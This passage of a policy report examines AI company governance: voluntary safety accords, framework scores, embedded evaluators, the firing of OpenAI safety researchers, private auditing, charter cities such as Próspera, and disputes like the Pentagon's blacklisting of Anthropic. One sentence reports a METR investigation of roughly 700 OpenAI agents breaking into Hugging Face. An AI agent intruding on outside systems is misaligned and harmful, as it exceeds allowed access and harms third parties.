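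Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be precise, fit each company's role and let the public verify what companies have done. The 2026 accord meets these conditions only in part. The December deadlines made it more precise, but Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, has the same four steps as Anthropic, which develops models. Under these steps, audit reports go to a company's board, and the company does not have to publish them.

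### Scores on safety frameworks

A company can also keep a promise that was too weak to matter. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) looked for this problem in the frameworks that twelve companies published after the Seoul summit. They assessed each framework against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries, covering how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks and assign responsibility for them.

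The frameworks scored between 8% and 35%. A company that copied the best practice from every framework could have scored 52%. Almost none of the companies stated in numbers how much risk they would accept, said which AI capabilities would make them pause development, or had a systematic way to look for unknown risks.

The missing numbers make a framework hard to enforce. An auditor can dispute a company's estimate if it promises to keep the chance of a serious accident below one in a million per year, but a company that promises to keep risks "acceptable" can decide afterwards what that means. The scores are low partly because the industries used for comparison have had decades to develop their methods, and nobody can yet calculate the chance of an AI catastrophe with much confidence. But companies also left out practices that their competitors had already adopted, which these difficulties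 don't explain.

### The EU code of practice

Unlike the accord, the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models is backed by legal duties. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, though the safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. By the time the duties began to apply in August 2025, the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, the French company Mistral, and OpenAI.

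Meta refused to sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and complained that the copyright rules overreached. Both companies still had to meet their duties under the Act.

The European Commission promised the code's signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. It also reportedly invited them to join a task force that would help implement the code, according to Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*. Signing may therefore give a company more influence over how officials apply the code.

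Meta rejected a code that helps the EU enforce a law, then drafted an American accord without penalties. We would expect this from a company that prefers pledges to binding rules, though Meta may also have sincerely objected to the code's contents. Amazon and Microsoft signed the European code but not the American accord, so Meta's pattern does not hold across the industry.

### Evaluators inside companies

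The accord relies on outside auditors, who need access to a company's systems and the freedom to report what they find. Two arrangements announced in autumn 2026 show how much the terms can vary. Anthropic described its arrangement with METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, in *An update on independent evaluators*. OpenAI described its arrangement with METR and three other organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

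| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six METR staff members | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each organisation |
| Right to publish | Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports | Assessors publish independently |
| Company's control over reports | Can require narrow redactions | Can redact confidential information and request delays |

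METR's access at Anthropic appears broader. Evaluators with an employee's access may come across problems that nobody asked them to study, whereas an agreed scope can exclude a subject before work begins. Delays also matter, because a warning about a model is much less useful after its release. OpenAI's arrangement has the advantage of involving several organisations, which may notice different problems. Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access than METR and more limited rights to publish.

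Anthropic compares METR's staff to resident bank examiners, but METR's only power is to publish what it finds. No law requires either company to continue its arrangement.

Publishing can still matter. In August 2026 METR released an investigation of OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and reported that about 700 agents had taken part in the attack. Although the report was embarrassing, OpenAI later gave METR one of its four assessor roles.

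### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Outside evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's report on the dispute, OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The company also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

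The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was part of his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from openly disagreeing about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. An employee can break a confidentiality rule while raising a real safety problem, and a company can apply a legitimate rule more strictly to people who cause it trouble. To judge the case, outsiders would need to see what the researchers shared, what the policy allowed and how OpenAI had treated similar breaches.

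Even a justified dismissal could make employees more cautious. An engineer who is unsure what she may tell an evaluator will probably say less, and the evaluator may never learn what she left out. Companies could reduce this problem by stating in advance which information employees may share with evaluators and protecting those who follow the rule.

### Who controls the board

The accord's last check is a committee of independent directors. Directors usually count as independent if they do not work for the company or have significant business with it. But whoever elects the board can often replace them. Zuckerberg, for example, is Meta's chief executive and holds a majority of its votes, so he could vote out the members of any committee overseeing him.

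Anthropic has a different structure, which it set out in October 2026 when it filed to sell shares to the public. Fortune reported how the filing divides control:

- **The Long-Term Benefit Trust** elects a majority of the board. Its trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock, so they do not personally profit when the share price rises.
- **The seven co-founders** control 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else, through a single share held by a company they own together. They keep this vote even if they give away most of their stock, and each has pledged to give away 80%. Their control ends if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days.
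- **Public shareholders** have almost no control.

This gives Anthropic's directors some protection from investors who want faster profits. A board that delayed a profitable model for safety reasons would not have to fear being voted out by public shareholders. But shareholders also could not stop the trustees and founders from making a dangerous decision together. The trust's power has no end date, but it can be amended, so how much protection it gives depends on how hard it is to amend.

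The filing shows who has the legal power to choose directors, but not whether the trustees would replace a director who ignored an auditor's warning. That depends on the trustees' judgement and on how much the auditor tells them.

### The case for private governance

Some scholars want private organisations to enforce rules under government supervision. They argue that AI changes quickly and that governments have trouble hiring people who understand it. Specialist private bodies could pay higher salaries and update their tests more often.

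Dean Ball, who later worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, proposed one version in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The government would license private bodies to write safety standards and certify developers that meet them. Developers that chose to take part would get protection from lawsuits over harm caused by customers who misuse their models. The protection would not cover reckless developers. The government could withdraw a private body's licence if it ignored violations.

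The reward is meant to strengthen weak pledges, because a developer that loses its certificate also loses the reward. But people harmed by a certified model would find it harder to get compensation. If the standards were poor, the public would have given up some of its right to sue for little safety in return.

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a law and economics scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose a system that, unlike Ball's, would be compulsory. AI companies would have to buy regulatory services from a licensed private regulator, though they could choose which one. Elected governments would set the goals, such as a maximum accident rate, and the private regulators would compete to find the best ways of achieving them.

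Like these proposals, the accord uses private auditors, but it lacks the proposals' legal provisions. Nobody licenses the auditors, the government has not set a measurable safety goal, and companies lose no legal benefit if they fail.

### When clients choose their auditors

The main objection to private governance is that auditors who depend on a company for business may go easy on it to avoid losing it to a more lenient auditor. Credit rating agencies faced this criticism after the 2008 financial crisis, because banks had paid them to rate investments that later collapsed.

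An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives more direct evidence. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, found that these auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some readings. These auditors reported much more honestly, and the factories cut their pollution.

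The result suggests that auditors' independence from their clients and checks on their work can make a large difference. But pollution is easier to measure than AI safety. Someone can return to a factory and take a second reading, while two competent evaluators may disagree about whether a model is dangerous.

Payment rules can also fail in a less obvious way. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses game theory to compare two ways for a government to pay private regulators in a regulatory market. Under a "bounty incentive", the government pays them only when they catch unsafe behaviour. Under a "vigilant incentive", it pays them by default but withholds the money if it discovers unsafe behaviour they should have caught.

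Bounties seem likely to make regulators work hard, but companies can adapt. Suppose companies behave safely when their regulator is careful and take risks when it is careless. The government's payment is $10 million, and being careful costs the regulator $2 million. With these invented figures, the regulator earns:

| Payment rule | Careful regulator | Careless regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Bounty | −$2 million | $0 |
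| Vigilant | $8 million | $0 if the government discovers the failure |

Under the bounty, a careful regulator that has made the company behave finds nothing to report, so it receives no payment and loses money. This gives regulators a reason to become careless, which gives companies a reason to take risks. The vigilant incentive instead pays the careful regulator for preventing the problem.

The vigilant rule works only if the government discovers enough of the failures that regulators miss. If it discovers a share *q* of them, a careless regulator expects to earn $10 million × (1 − *q*). Being careful pays better when:

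8 > 10 × (1 − *q*), so *q* > 0.2

The government would have to discover more than one in five missed failures. A regulatory market can spare officials from writing detailed technical rules, but they still need enough expertise to check the private regulators' work. The model does not estimate how often real AI auditors are careless.

Under the 2026 accord, companies choose their own auditors, and no public body is responsible for rechecking the results. The White House task force could do this, but the deadlines it agreed in December do not include it. Until somebody does, an auditor may lose a client by reporting too many problems and risks mainly its reputation if it misses one.

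## Case studies: leaving a jurisdiction or building a new one

A company that dislikes both a law and the pledges offered in its place can try to get out of the law's reach. It can threaten to leave a market or withhold a product there, put its data centres under another government, or help found a jurisdiction with its own rules. AI companies have often withheld products and are building many data centres abroad, but there is almost no sign that frontier developers are using newly founded jurisdictions.

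### Threatening to leave the EU, or withholding a product

In May 2023, while the EU was still drafting the AI Act, Sam Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI would "cease operating" in the EU if it could not comply. Two days later he wrote that the company had no plans to leave. It announced a Dublin office that September and later signed the EU's Code of Practice. TIME reported that OpenAI had already lobbied EU officials in 2022 to keep general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 out of the high-risk category, and the final Act gave such models separate duties. Because the lobbying came before the threat, it is hard to tell whether the threat had any further effect.

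Withholding one product costs much less than leaving, since the company keeps its other sales in the region.

| Product | What the company did | Law in dispute | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's chatbot Bard | Left the EU out of a wide launch in May 2023 | Data protection | Launched there in July 2023, with changes |
| Apple Intelligence | Said in June 2024 that it would hold the product back | Digital Markets Act, a competition law | Reached EU iPhones in spring 2025 |
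| Meta's Llama models that handle images | Said in July 2024 that it would not release them in the EU | Mainly data protection | The licence for Llama 4 still excluded EU companies in April 2025 |

None of these disputes was mainly about the AI Act, whose duties for general-purpose models had not yet begun. Google responded to the Irish data protection regulator's complaint of too little information by adding explanations and user controls before the launch. Apple's delay ended without a change in the law.

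Of the companies that withheld AI models from the EU, Meta held out longest. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to confirm that companies may train AI on personal data when they have a "legitimate interest" in doing so. Meta had wanted this, but so had many other companies, so the proposal is weak evidence that withholding the models worked. Withholding them also lost Meta no direct sales, because it gave the Llama models away. Leaving the EU altogether would be far more expensive. Europe, including countries outside the EU, supplied about 23% of Meta's revenue in 2024.

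### Data centres in the Gulf

In May 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster of AI computers in Abu Dhabi. The Emirati company G42 agreed to build it, and OpenAI and Oracle agreed to run it. Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, Humain, has made similar plans with Nvidia and xAI.

A Gulf data centre adds a government to those its owner has to satisfy. Emirati or Saudi law covers the land, the staff and much of the data processing. In November 2025, the US government used its export controls to approve the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced chips each to G42 and Humain, subject to security and reporting requirements. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 can also require American cloud providers to hand over data they control, wherever they store it. The EU AI Act still covers models offered to Europeans.

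The companies' stated reasons were mostly commercial. OpenAI stressed in its announcement that the site could serve users within 2,000 miles, an area with up to half the world's population. The Emirates also offered cheap energy and finance. In a 2025 memo to Anthropic's staff, which Wired published, Dario Amodei wrote that the company was seeking Gulf investment for access to capital, but he still opposed large training clusters in the region on security grounds.

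OpenAI did not publicly cite lighter AI rules as a reason, though a company would gain little by advertising that motive. The clearest legal inducement was a Saudi bill, published for consultation in April 2025, that proposed "data embassies", data centres in Saudi Arabia where another country's law would govern the data. This could reassure a foreign government that its citizens' records would keep their usual protection. It could also let companies choose among legal systems, depending on which countries Saudi Arabia accepted as partners.

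### Computing in orbit

In November 2025 Google announced Project Suncatcher, a research plan to put its AI chips on solar-powered satellites, with two prototypes due by early 2027. In January 2026 SpaceX asked the US Federal Communications Commission for permission to launch up to a million satellites to serve as data centres. Both companies gave energy as their main reason. Google estimated that a solar panel in the right orbit could produce up to eight times as much power as one on Earth. It calculated that launch prices would have to fall to about $200 per kilogram before the running costs could compete with those of data centres on the ground. Supporters sometimes mention the slow permits for buildings and power lines on Earth, which come from construction rules rather than AI rules.

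Orbit belongs to no state, but a satellite there remains under the jurisdiction of the country that registers it. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 sets this rule and also requires governments to authorise and supervise what their companies do in space. An orbital data centre that SpaceX registered in the United States would therefore be under American law.

A company might try to register its satellites in a more lenient country, as many shipowners do with ships. It would still need somewhere to launch from, and the launching country has a reason to impose conditions because it shares liability for damage the satellite causes. American companies need a US licence even to launch from abroad.

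### From cyberspace to the network state

The idea of escaping the state altogether is older than today's AI companies. In 1996 the internet activist John Perry Barlow published *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace*, in which he told governments they had "no sovereignty where we gather". Barlow thought cyberspace had no territory, so nobody needed to buy land or found a city to escape the state.

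A year later, *The Sovereign Individual*, by James Dale Davidson and William Rees-Mogg, applied a similar idea to money. It predicted that encryption and digital currency would let successful people move their wealth beyond the reach of tax authorities, and that governments would then have to compete for residents as businesses compete for customers. Peter Thiel wrote a preface for the 2020 edition.

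In 2009 the economist Paul Romer proposed "charter cities". A poor country would set aside empty land, adopt new rules there and let people decide whether to move in. In Romer's version, a foreign government with a good reputation could guarantee the rules. Atal and colleagues describe the plan as leasing land to foreign corporations, which is closer to what later happened in Honduras. Romer advised the Honduran government on its first attempt but left in 2012, complaining that the government had kept the planned oversight body out of a deal with an investor.

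In *The Network State* (2022), the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Balaji Srinivasan reversed Romer's order. A community first forms online, then pools its money to buy pieces of land around the world and eventually seeks diplomatic recognition. Recognition is the difficult step, because existing governments have to grant it. Praxis, a startup with similar ambitions, tried to buy Greenland, but its founder, Dryden Brown, reported that the Greenlanders "do not want to be bought".

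American versions have mostly been more modest. In 2021 Nevada's governor proposed letting technology companies form local governments, with their own taxes and courts, if they bought at least 78 square miles of land and invested $1 billion. He soon backed down after public criticism. In Texas, voters, most of whom worked for SpaceX, voted in 2025 to create a city called Starbase. Atal and colleagues cite planning documents suggesting that the city could appoint its own environmental regulators, but Starbase is an ordinary Texas municipality and remains under state and federal law.

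### Próspera's legal basis and powers

Próspera, on the Honduran island of Roatán, is the best-known attempt to put these ideas into practice. Its legal history begins with an earlier law on special regions, which the Honduran Supreme Court struck down in October 2012. Juan Orlando Hernández, then president of Congress, oversaw the removal of four of the judges responsible, according to Criterio.hn's *ZEDE Próspera*.

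In 2013 Honduras's Congress amended three articles of the constitution and passed a law creating "employment and economic development zones", known by their Spanish initials as ZEDEs. The reconstituted Supreme Court upheld the framework the following year. According to the *Claimants' Memorial* (2025), a legal filing by Honduras Próspera Inc., the American company that built Próspera, zones could make their own regulations, collect taxes, sign contracts and use separate courts. National law still covered defence, foreign relations, elections and passports.

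Creating a zone normally required a two-thirds vote in Congress and a local referendum. Thinly populated areas were exempt, and the law approved such areas along the Caribbean coast in advance. Landowners there could add their property to a zone by declaring it before a notary. A national committee approved Próspera in December 2017.

*Honduras Próspera*, a page on the website of the company's co-founder Erick Brimen, describes the rules inside the zone:

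- **Choice of regulation.** Companies in regulated industries can follow Honduran law, the law of one of about thirty other countries, or a rule tailored to them.
- **Low taxes.** The effective income tax is 5% for individuals and 1% for companies.
- **Private dispute resolution.** An arbitration centre has to resolve many cases within sixty days, compared with a national average of about twenty months.

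The company makes money by developing land and charging fees for governance, and it also has strong influence over the zone's rules. A new rule needs a two-thirds majority of the nine-member council, or six votes. Residents will eventually elect five members and the promoter appoints the other four, so the residents' members cannot pass a rule without the vote of at least one promoter appointee.

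Próspera's residents gain more power as its population grows. At 1,000 residents, they can nominate the Technical Secretary, who is the zone's chief executive officer. At 10,000, they can repeal any rule by direct vote. In March 2026 Próspera had 2,399 registered residents, but only 255 of them lived there. The rest were "e-residents", who sign up online.

### The repeal and the court ruling

Local opposition began in Crawfish Rock, a fishing village beside the zone. Residents had thought the development was just another hotel, according to Inside Climate News' *In Honduras, Libertarians and Legal Claims Threaten to Bankrupt a Nation*. The opposition spread, and Xiomara Castro won the presidency in late 2021 on a platform that included repealing the zones.

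Congress repealed the zone law in April 2022. Removing the constitutional provisions required a second vote in the next annual session, but that vote never succeeded. The Supreme Court declared the whole framework unconstitutional in September 2024, by eight votes to seven. It applied the ruling retroactively, as if the zones had never been legal.

Próspera's owners call the court that ruled against the zones "stacked". Astral Codex Ten's *Model City Monday 2/3/25* (2025), a blog post by a writer who follows such projects, points out that conservatives had packed the earlier court that approved the zones, whereas the later appointments were routine. Each side won after its allies had chosen the judges, so neither ruling is good evidence of what a neutral court would have decided.

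Próspera kept operating and asked its residents to sign a new agreement. Colindres explained in *A Letter from Próspera ZEDE's Technical Secretary* that, under this agreement, US-registered companies would take over whatever functions they could by contract if the state no longer recognised the zone as a government. These companies would control access to private property and settle disputes between residents.

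But a contract binds only the people who sign it. Colindres warned that a company formed under Próspera's law might have no limited liability towards outsiders, so its owners might have to pay its debts themselves. Businesses could also face double taxation and criminal liability. He suggested that residents consider complying with the laws of "greater Honduras", which the zone had offered to replace.

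### The arbitration claim

Próspera had a stronger position outside Honduras. In December 2022 its owners brought a claim under a trade agreement between the United States, Central American countries and the Dominican Republic. The case is before an arbitration tribunal at ICSID, the World Bank's centre for disputes between investors and states.

The owners argue that Honduras promised them legal stability for fifty years. The zone law itself protected investors for at least ten years after a repeal, but Honduras later signed an investment treaty with Kuwait that guaranteed fifty. The owners say that a clause in the zone law and another in the trade agreement entitle them to treatment as good as Kuwaiti investors receive. If the tribunal agrees, the treaty with Kuwait will have limited what Honduran voters could change for investors from another country.

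In October 2025 the owners asked the tribunal to restore their rights or award $1.63 billion, so the claim is now much smaller than the roughly $10.8 billion that news reports often give. Their experts valued the business at $1.69 billion if Honduras had left the zones alone, and at $63.7 million as it stood. The difference is nearly ten times the $166 million that the owners say they had raised, and roughly 4% of Honduras's annual economic output. The tribunal has not accepted the owners' figures.

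The tribunal also could not simply reinstate the zone, because the trade agreement lets a losing government pay money instead of returning property. Honduras therefore realistically risks having to pay a large sum, and that risk could still make other governments hesitate before repealing a similar law.

Honduras left ICSID in 2024, but this did not end a case that had already begun. Castro's successor, Nasry Asfura, re-signed the convention on 6 March 2026 to attract investors. Civil society and Indigenous groups objected (IISD, *Honduras Rejoins ICSID, Deepening Exposure to Multi-Billion Dollar Claims*, 2026). Honduras became a member again on 16 August (El Heraldo, *Honduras regresa al Ciadi el 16 de agosto*, 2026).

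The dispute continued after the change of president. Honduras had asked the tribunal to rule on its objections to jurisdiction before hearing the rest of the case. The tribunal refused in ICSID's *Procedural Order No 6* (2026). Mealey's *Honduras’ Bid To Bifurcate $1.6B Island City Arbitration Denied By Tribunal* (2026) explains that the objections were too closely tied to the merits. The decision was procedural, so it gives little indication of who will win.

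Relations worsened again in September, when Próspera appointed its own civil prosecutor. Lopez (2026) reported in *PGR no descarta acudir a tribunales por nombramiento de fiscal* that Honduras's state attorney considered the appointment incompatible with Honduran law. The attorney's office then filed a complaint against two people linked to Próspera, and Próspera responded by asking for talks, according to El Heraldo's *Próspera propone diálogo con instituciones hondureñas tras denuncia de la PGR* (2026).

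*Investing in Honduras as a Foreigner 2026* (Cruz, 2026) described the zones that month as "legally void". Opponents of the zones still fear a revival. The left-wing Spanish outlet Tercera Información reported in October, in *Honduras* (2026), that a new push to privatise territory was under way. For now, Próspera continues to operate without a legal status that the Honduran courts accept.

### Freedom Cities

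In a March 2023 campaign video, Donald Trump proposed a government contest to build up to ten new "Freedom Cities" on federal land. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, published a more detailed plan in April 2025 to build about twenty cities over four or five decades, with a map of possible sites. The Freedom Cities Coalition, an advocacy group connected to Próspera, has also lobbied for the idea.

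A draft bill by law professor Tom W. Bell would make the cities federal enclaves, where federal authority largely replaces the surrounding state's. A board from three government departments could waive regulations, and the draft lists laws on tax, clean water and workplace safety among the possible exemptions. Residents could not vote in state elections. An AI company based in such a city might escape some state laws on work done there, but the surrounding state could still regulate what the company sold to people elsewhere in the state.

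Congress has not created any Freedom Cities, and even selling federal land for them would be difficult. In June 2025, Senator Mike Lee of Utah withdrew a plan to sell federal land for housing after other western Republicans opposed it.

### Competition between legal systems

Advocates of new jurisdictions argue that governments improve when people can leave zones with bad rules and other places can copy good ones. They often cite the Dubai International Financial Centre, which attracted banks by adopting its own commercial law and courts. But Dubai's government created the centre and still supports it, so its success may depend on political backing that Próspera lost.

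They also want faster trials of new technology. Próspera has attracted biotechnology companies that offer or test treatments without waiting for American approval. La Prensa's *Próspera firma alianza con empresa alemana y anuncia proyectos de innovación* (2026) reported that Próspera agreed in July 2026 to work with a subsidiary of the German company Merck KGaA. Early access may help patients who have no other treatment, but a clinic that sells a therapy without a controlled trial may never find out whether it works.

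The argument for competition between jurisdictions is weaker when harm spreads beyond a zone's borders. A patient who travels to Roatán for an experimental therapy takes most of the risk herself. But if a developer in a lightly regulated zone released an AI model that helped people carry out cyberattacks, most of the victims would live elsewhere and would have had no say in the zone's rules.

Critics object to the authority the founders want. In a collection with colleagues, Maha Rafi Atal argues that charter-city advocates see themselves as a new kind of sovereign, with a right to govern others without outside interference. They buy land as private property and then ask a state to turn it into territory they can rule. She doubts that this is an escape from politics, since the same people spend heavily to influence governments.

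Próspera supports part of her argument. Its promoter obtained public powers through a friendly government, then used a treaty to resist an elected one. The villagers of Crawfish Rock have no comparable right to bring a claim against the company at ICSID. But the case is also evidence that such founders are not yet sovereign. One election and a court ruling removed the zone's legal basis, and its owners had to seek compensation from a tribunal that states created.

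### Frontier AI companies and private zones

No frontier AI company is known to have trained a leading model in a charter city or a network state. The 483 legal entities registered in Próspera in March 2026 may include some AI startups, but the city's best-known projects are in healthcare, finance and property.

Scale is one obstacle. Próspera raised $166 million for an entire settlement, while a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs tens of billions of dollars and uses as much electricity as a large city. A developer would also need US permission to export advanced chips to the zone. A zone cannot negotiate with the US government on equal terms, and the Honduran law did not allow zones to conduct their own foreign relations. A developer that moved to a zone would still be subject to the laws of the countries where it sells its model.

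Large states can also offer AI companies what they want without giving up authority over them. In July 2025 the US Department of Energy chose four federal sites for AI data centres and power plants, without creating a new city or separate legal system. Even investors who like the idea of leaving existing jurisdictions have not relied on it. Marc Andreessen has backed Praxis, but he has also spent heavily, through Leading the Future, on changing US law.

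## Case studies: conflicts between governments and technology companies

Most companies that dislike a government's demands stay in the country, and a few openly refuse to comply. The resulting conflicts can be compared by what the government wanted, what the company controlled, who gave way, and which power decided the outcome.

### Starlink in Ukraine

When Russia invaded in February 2022, Ukraine's digital minister publicly asked Elon Musk for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. SpaceX switched it on within hours, and Ukraine's army soon depended on it to direct artillery and fly drones.

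In September 2022, Ukraine sent explosive naval drones towards the Russian fleet in occupied Crimea. The drones needed Starlink to reach their targets, but SpaceX had not enabled it near that coast. Ukrainian officials asked Musk to turn it on. He refused, and the attack failed. Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk made the details public a year later, but it wrongly said that Musk had switched off existing coverage, an error Isaacson then corrected. Musk said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. He also said that American sanctions barred service in Crimea without government approval, in which case the refusal was partly American policy.

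In 2025 Reuters reported a more serious incident from the same month. According to its sources, Musk ordered engineers to cut coverage in parts of southern Ukraine during a counteroffensive, and Ukrainian troops lost contact with their drones while trying to surround a Russian position. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

Ukraine had no legal authority over SpaceX and no substitute for Starlink, so Musk could decide where its army had internet access. The US government had more leverage because SpaceX needs its launch licences and contracts. By June 2023 the Pentagon was paying for Starlink in Ukraine under a contract, which gave officials more influence over the service than when it was largely donated. Nobody has shown that Musk refused a US order to provide coverage. The case therefore shows a company overruling a foreign government at war, which is weaker evidence of corporate power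 than defying its own government would be.

### Ant Group and Alibaba

Jack Ma founded both Alibaba, China's largest online retailer, and its affiliate Ant Group, whose payment app Alipay had about a billion users. Ant also arranged small loans, with banks and other investors supplying about 98% of the money. Because Ant earned fees on every loan but bore only about 2% of the losses when borrowers defaulted, it had a reason to lend too freely.

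In late October 2020, days before Ant Group was to sell shares worth more than $34 billion, Jack Ma gave a speech accusing regulators of stifling innovation and Chinese banks of thinking like pawnshops. On 2 November, regulators summoned him and published draft rules that would make online lenders fund at least 30% of the loans they made jointly with banks. Ant had arranged about 1.7 trillion yuan of consumer loans. If the rule had applied to all of them, Ant would have had to fund 510 billion yuan itself, up from about 34 billion. On 3 November, the Shanghai stock exchange suspended the share sale.

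In April 2021 the government fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion, for pressing merchants to sell only on its platform. Ma gave up control of Ant in January 2023, and regulators fined Ant 7.1 billion yuan that July.

Ant controlled a payment system that much of the country used every day, but it needed official permission to sell shares and to lend. The government withdrew permission for the share sale within ten days of the speech, and neither company fought the action in court. The timing suggests that the speech provoked the government, though Ant's loans did pose a real danger. Beijing's wider crackdown erased a trillion dollars in market value, according to Daugirdas. In February 2025 Xi Jinping invited Ma to a meeting with business leaders, which investors took as a sign that the government wanted the industry's help again.

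### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic and the U.S. government disagreed over the terms on which the military could use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the history. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. The terms of use forbade lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. That autumn the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two.

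Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued that elected leaders, not technology executives, should decide how the military operates. Both positions have some merit, because laws can lag behind technology, and an army that must ask a supplier's permission has given that supplier some control over its operations.

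On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant to keep compromised products out of government systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs for national defence. The threats contradict each other, since they imply that Claude is both too dangerous for the government to use and essential to national defence.

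Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth forbade military contractors to do any business with it. Formal designations followed in March under two different laws. Anthropic challenged them in separate courts, and the outcomes differed:

| | Section 3252 of the defence code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
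|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct creates the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct at issue | Sabotage, malicious changes or other subversion | "Manipulating" a product so that it denies its function |
| Court | Federal district court, San Francisco | Federal appeals court, Washington |
| Ruling | Struck down, 27 August | Upheld 2–1, 25 September |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment. The government offered a four-page memo as its evidence of danger and no longer defended its main claim, that Anthropic could access models the military was already running. The day after the formal designation, the official who wrote the memo emailed Anthropic about a possible contract, saying "we are very close here". Lin also struck down the order to contractors because the law gave Hegseth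 no power to impose it, but she left the department free to choose another supplier.

According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the appeals court in Washington did not need to find hostile intent because, in its reading, the broader law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The court also rejected the retaliation claim, on the ground that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term and not for its views on regulation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought "manipulate" had to mean something deceptive, since it appears in a list with words such as "sabotage", and that an honest and open contract restriction did not qualify.

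The courts also considered how much control Anthropic had. Once the military installs a version of Claude, Anthropic cannot alter it, shut it down or see how the military uses it. Musk, by contrast, could switch off a network while soldiers were using it. The appeals court replied that the department would need newer versions, and that Anthropic shapes the behaviour of each one through training. This control is real but slower than switching off a network, and the department tests new versions before using them.

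Outside opinion was also divided. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. Technology trade associations and employees of OpenAI and Google filed briefs supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. One of those associations, CCIA, warned in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the appeals ruling leaves contractors unsure what might count as a risk.

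The legal result could still change. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The government was also expected to appeal against Lin's decision (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

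For now, neither side has given way on the contract. Anthropic kept its two restrictions and lost its Defense Department work. Other agencies may use Claude, and military contractors may deal with Anthropic on unrelated business. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in business (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Even so, in November it completed the largest initial share sale on record.

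### The June order and the withdrawn models

In early June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on the cybersecurity risks of advanced AI. It called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not create a licensing requirement. Just Security, a legal publication, explains that the order could not lawfully have created one, because it cites no statute that authorizes licensing and Congress had not passed a new law.

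On 12 June the Commerce Department used its existing powers to apply export controls to Anthropic's two most advanced models, and Anthropic withdrew them. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, describes the measure as a "chaotic federal ban" on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the version of the model that Anthropic had released to the public. Anthropic may have withdrawn the models for everyone because a public service cannot easily check every user's nationality. Both models returned on 1 July.

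Lee (2026) notes in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* that the withdrawal could have been a punishment aimed only at Anthropic, which was still fighting the Pentagon in court, but OpenAI's next release suggested that Anthropic was not the only target. On 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that, under government pressure, it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations that officials had vetted. It added that such vetting should not become the "long-term default", according to *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), an analysis by the risk-intelligence firm RANE.

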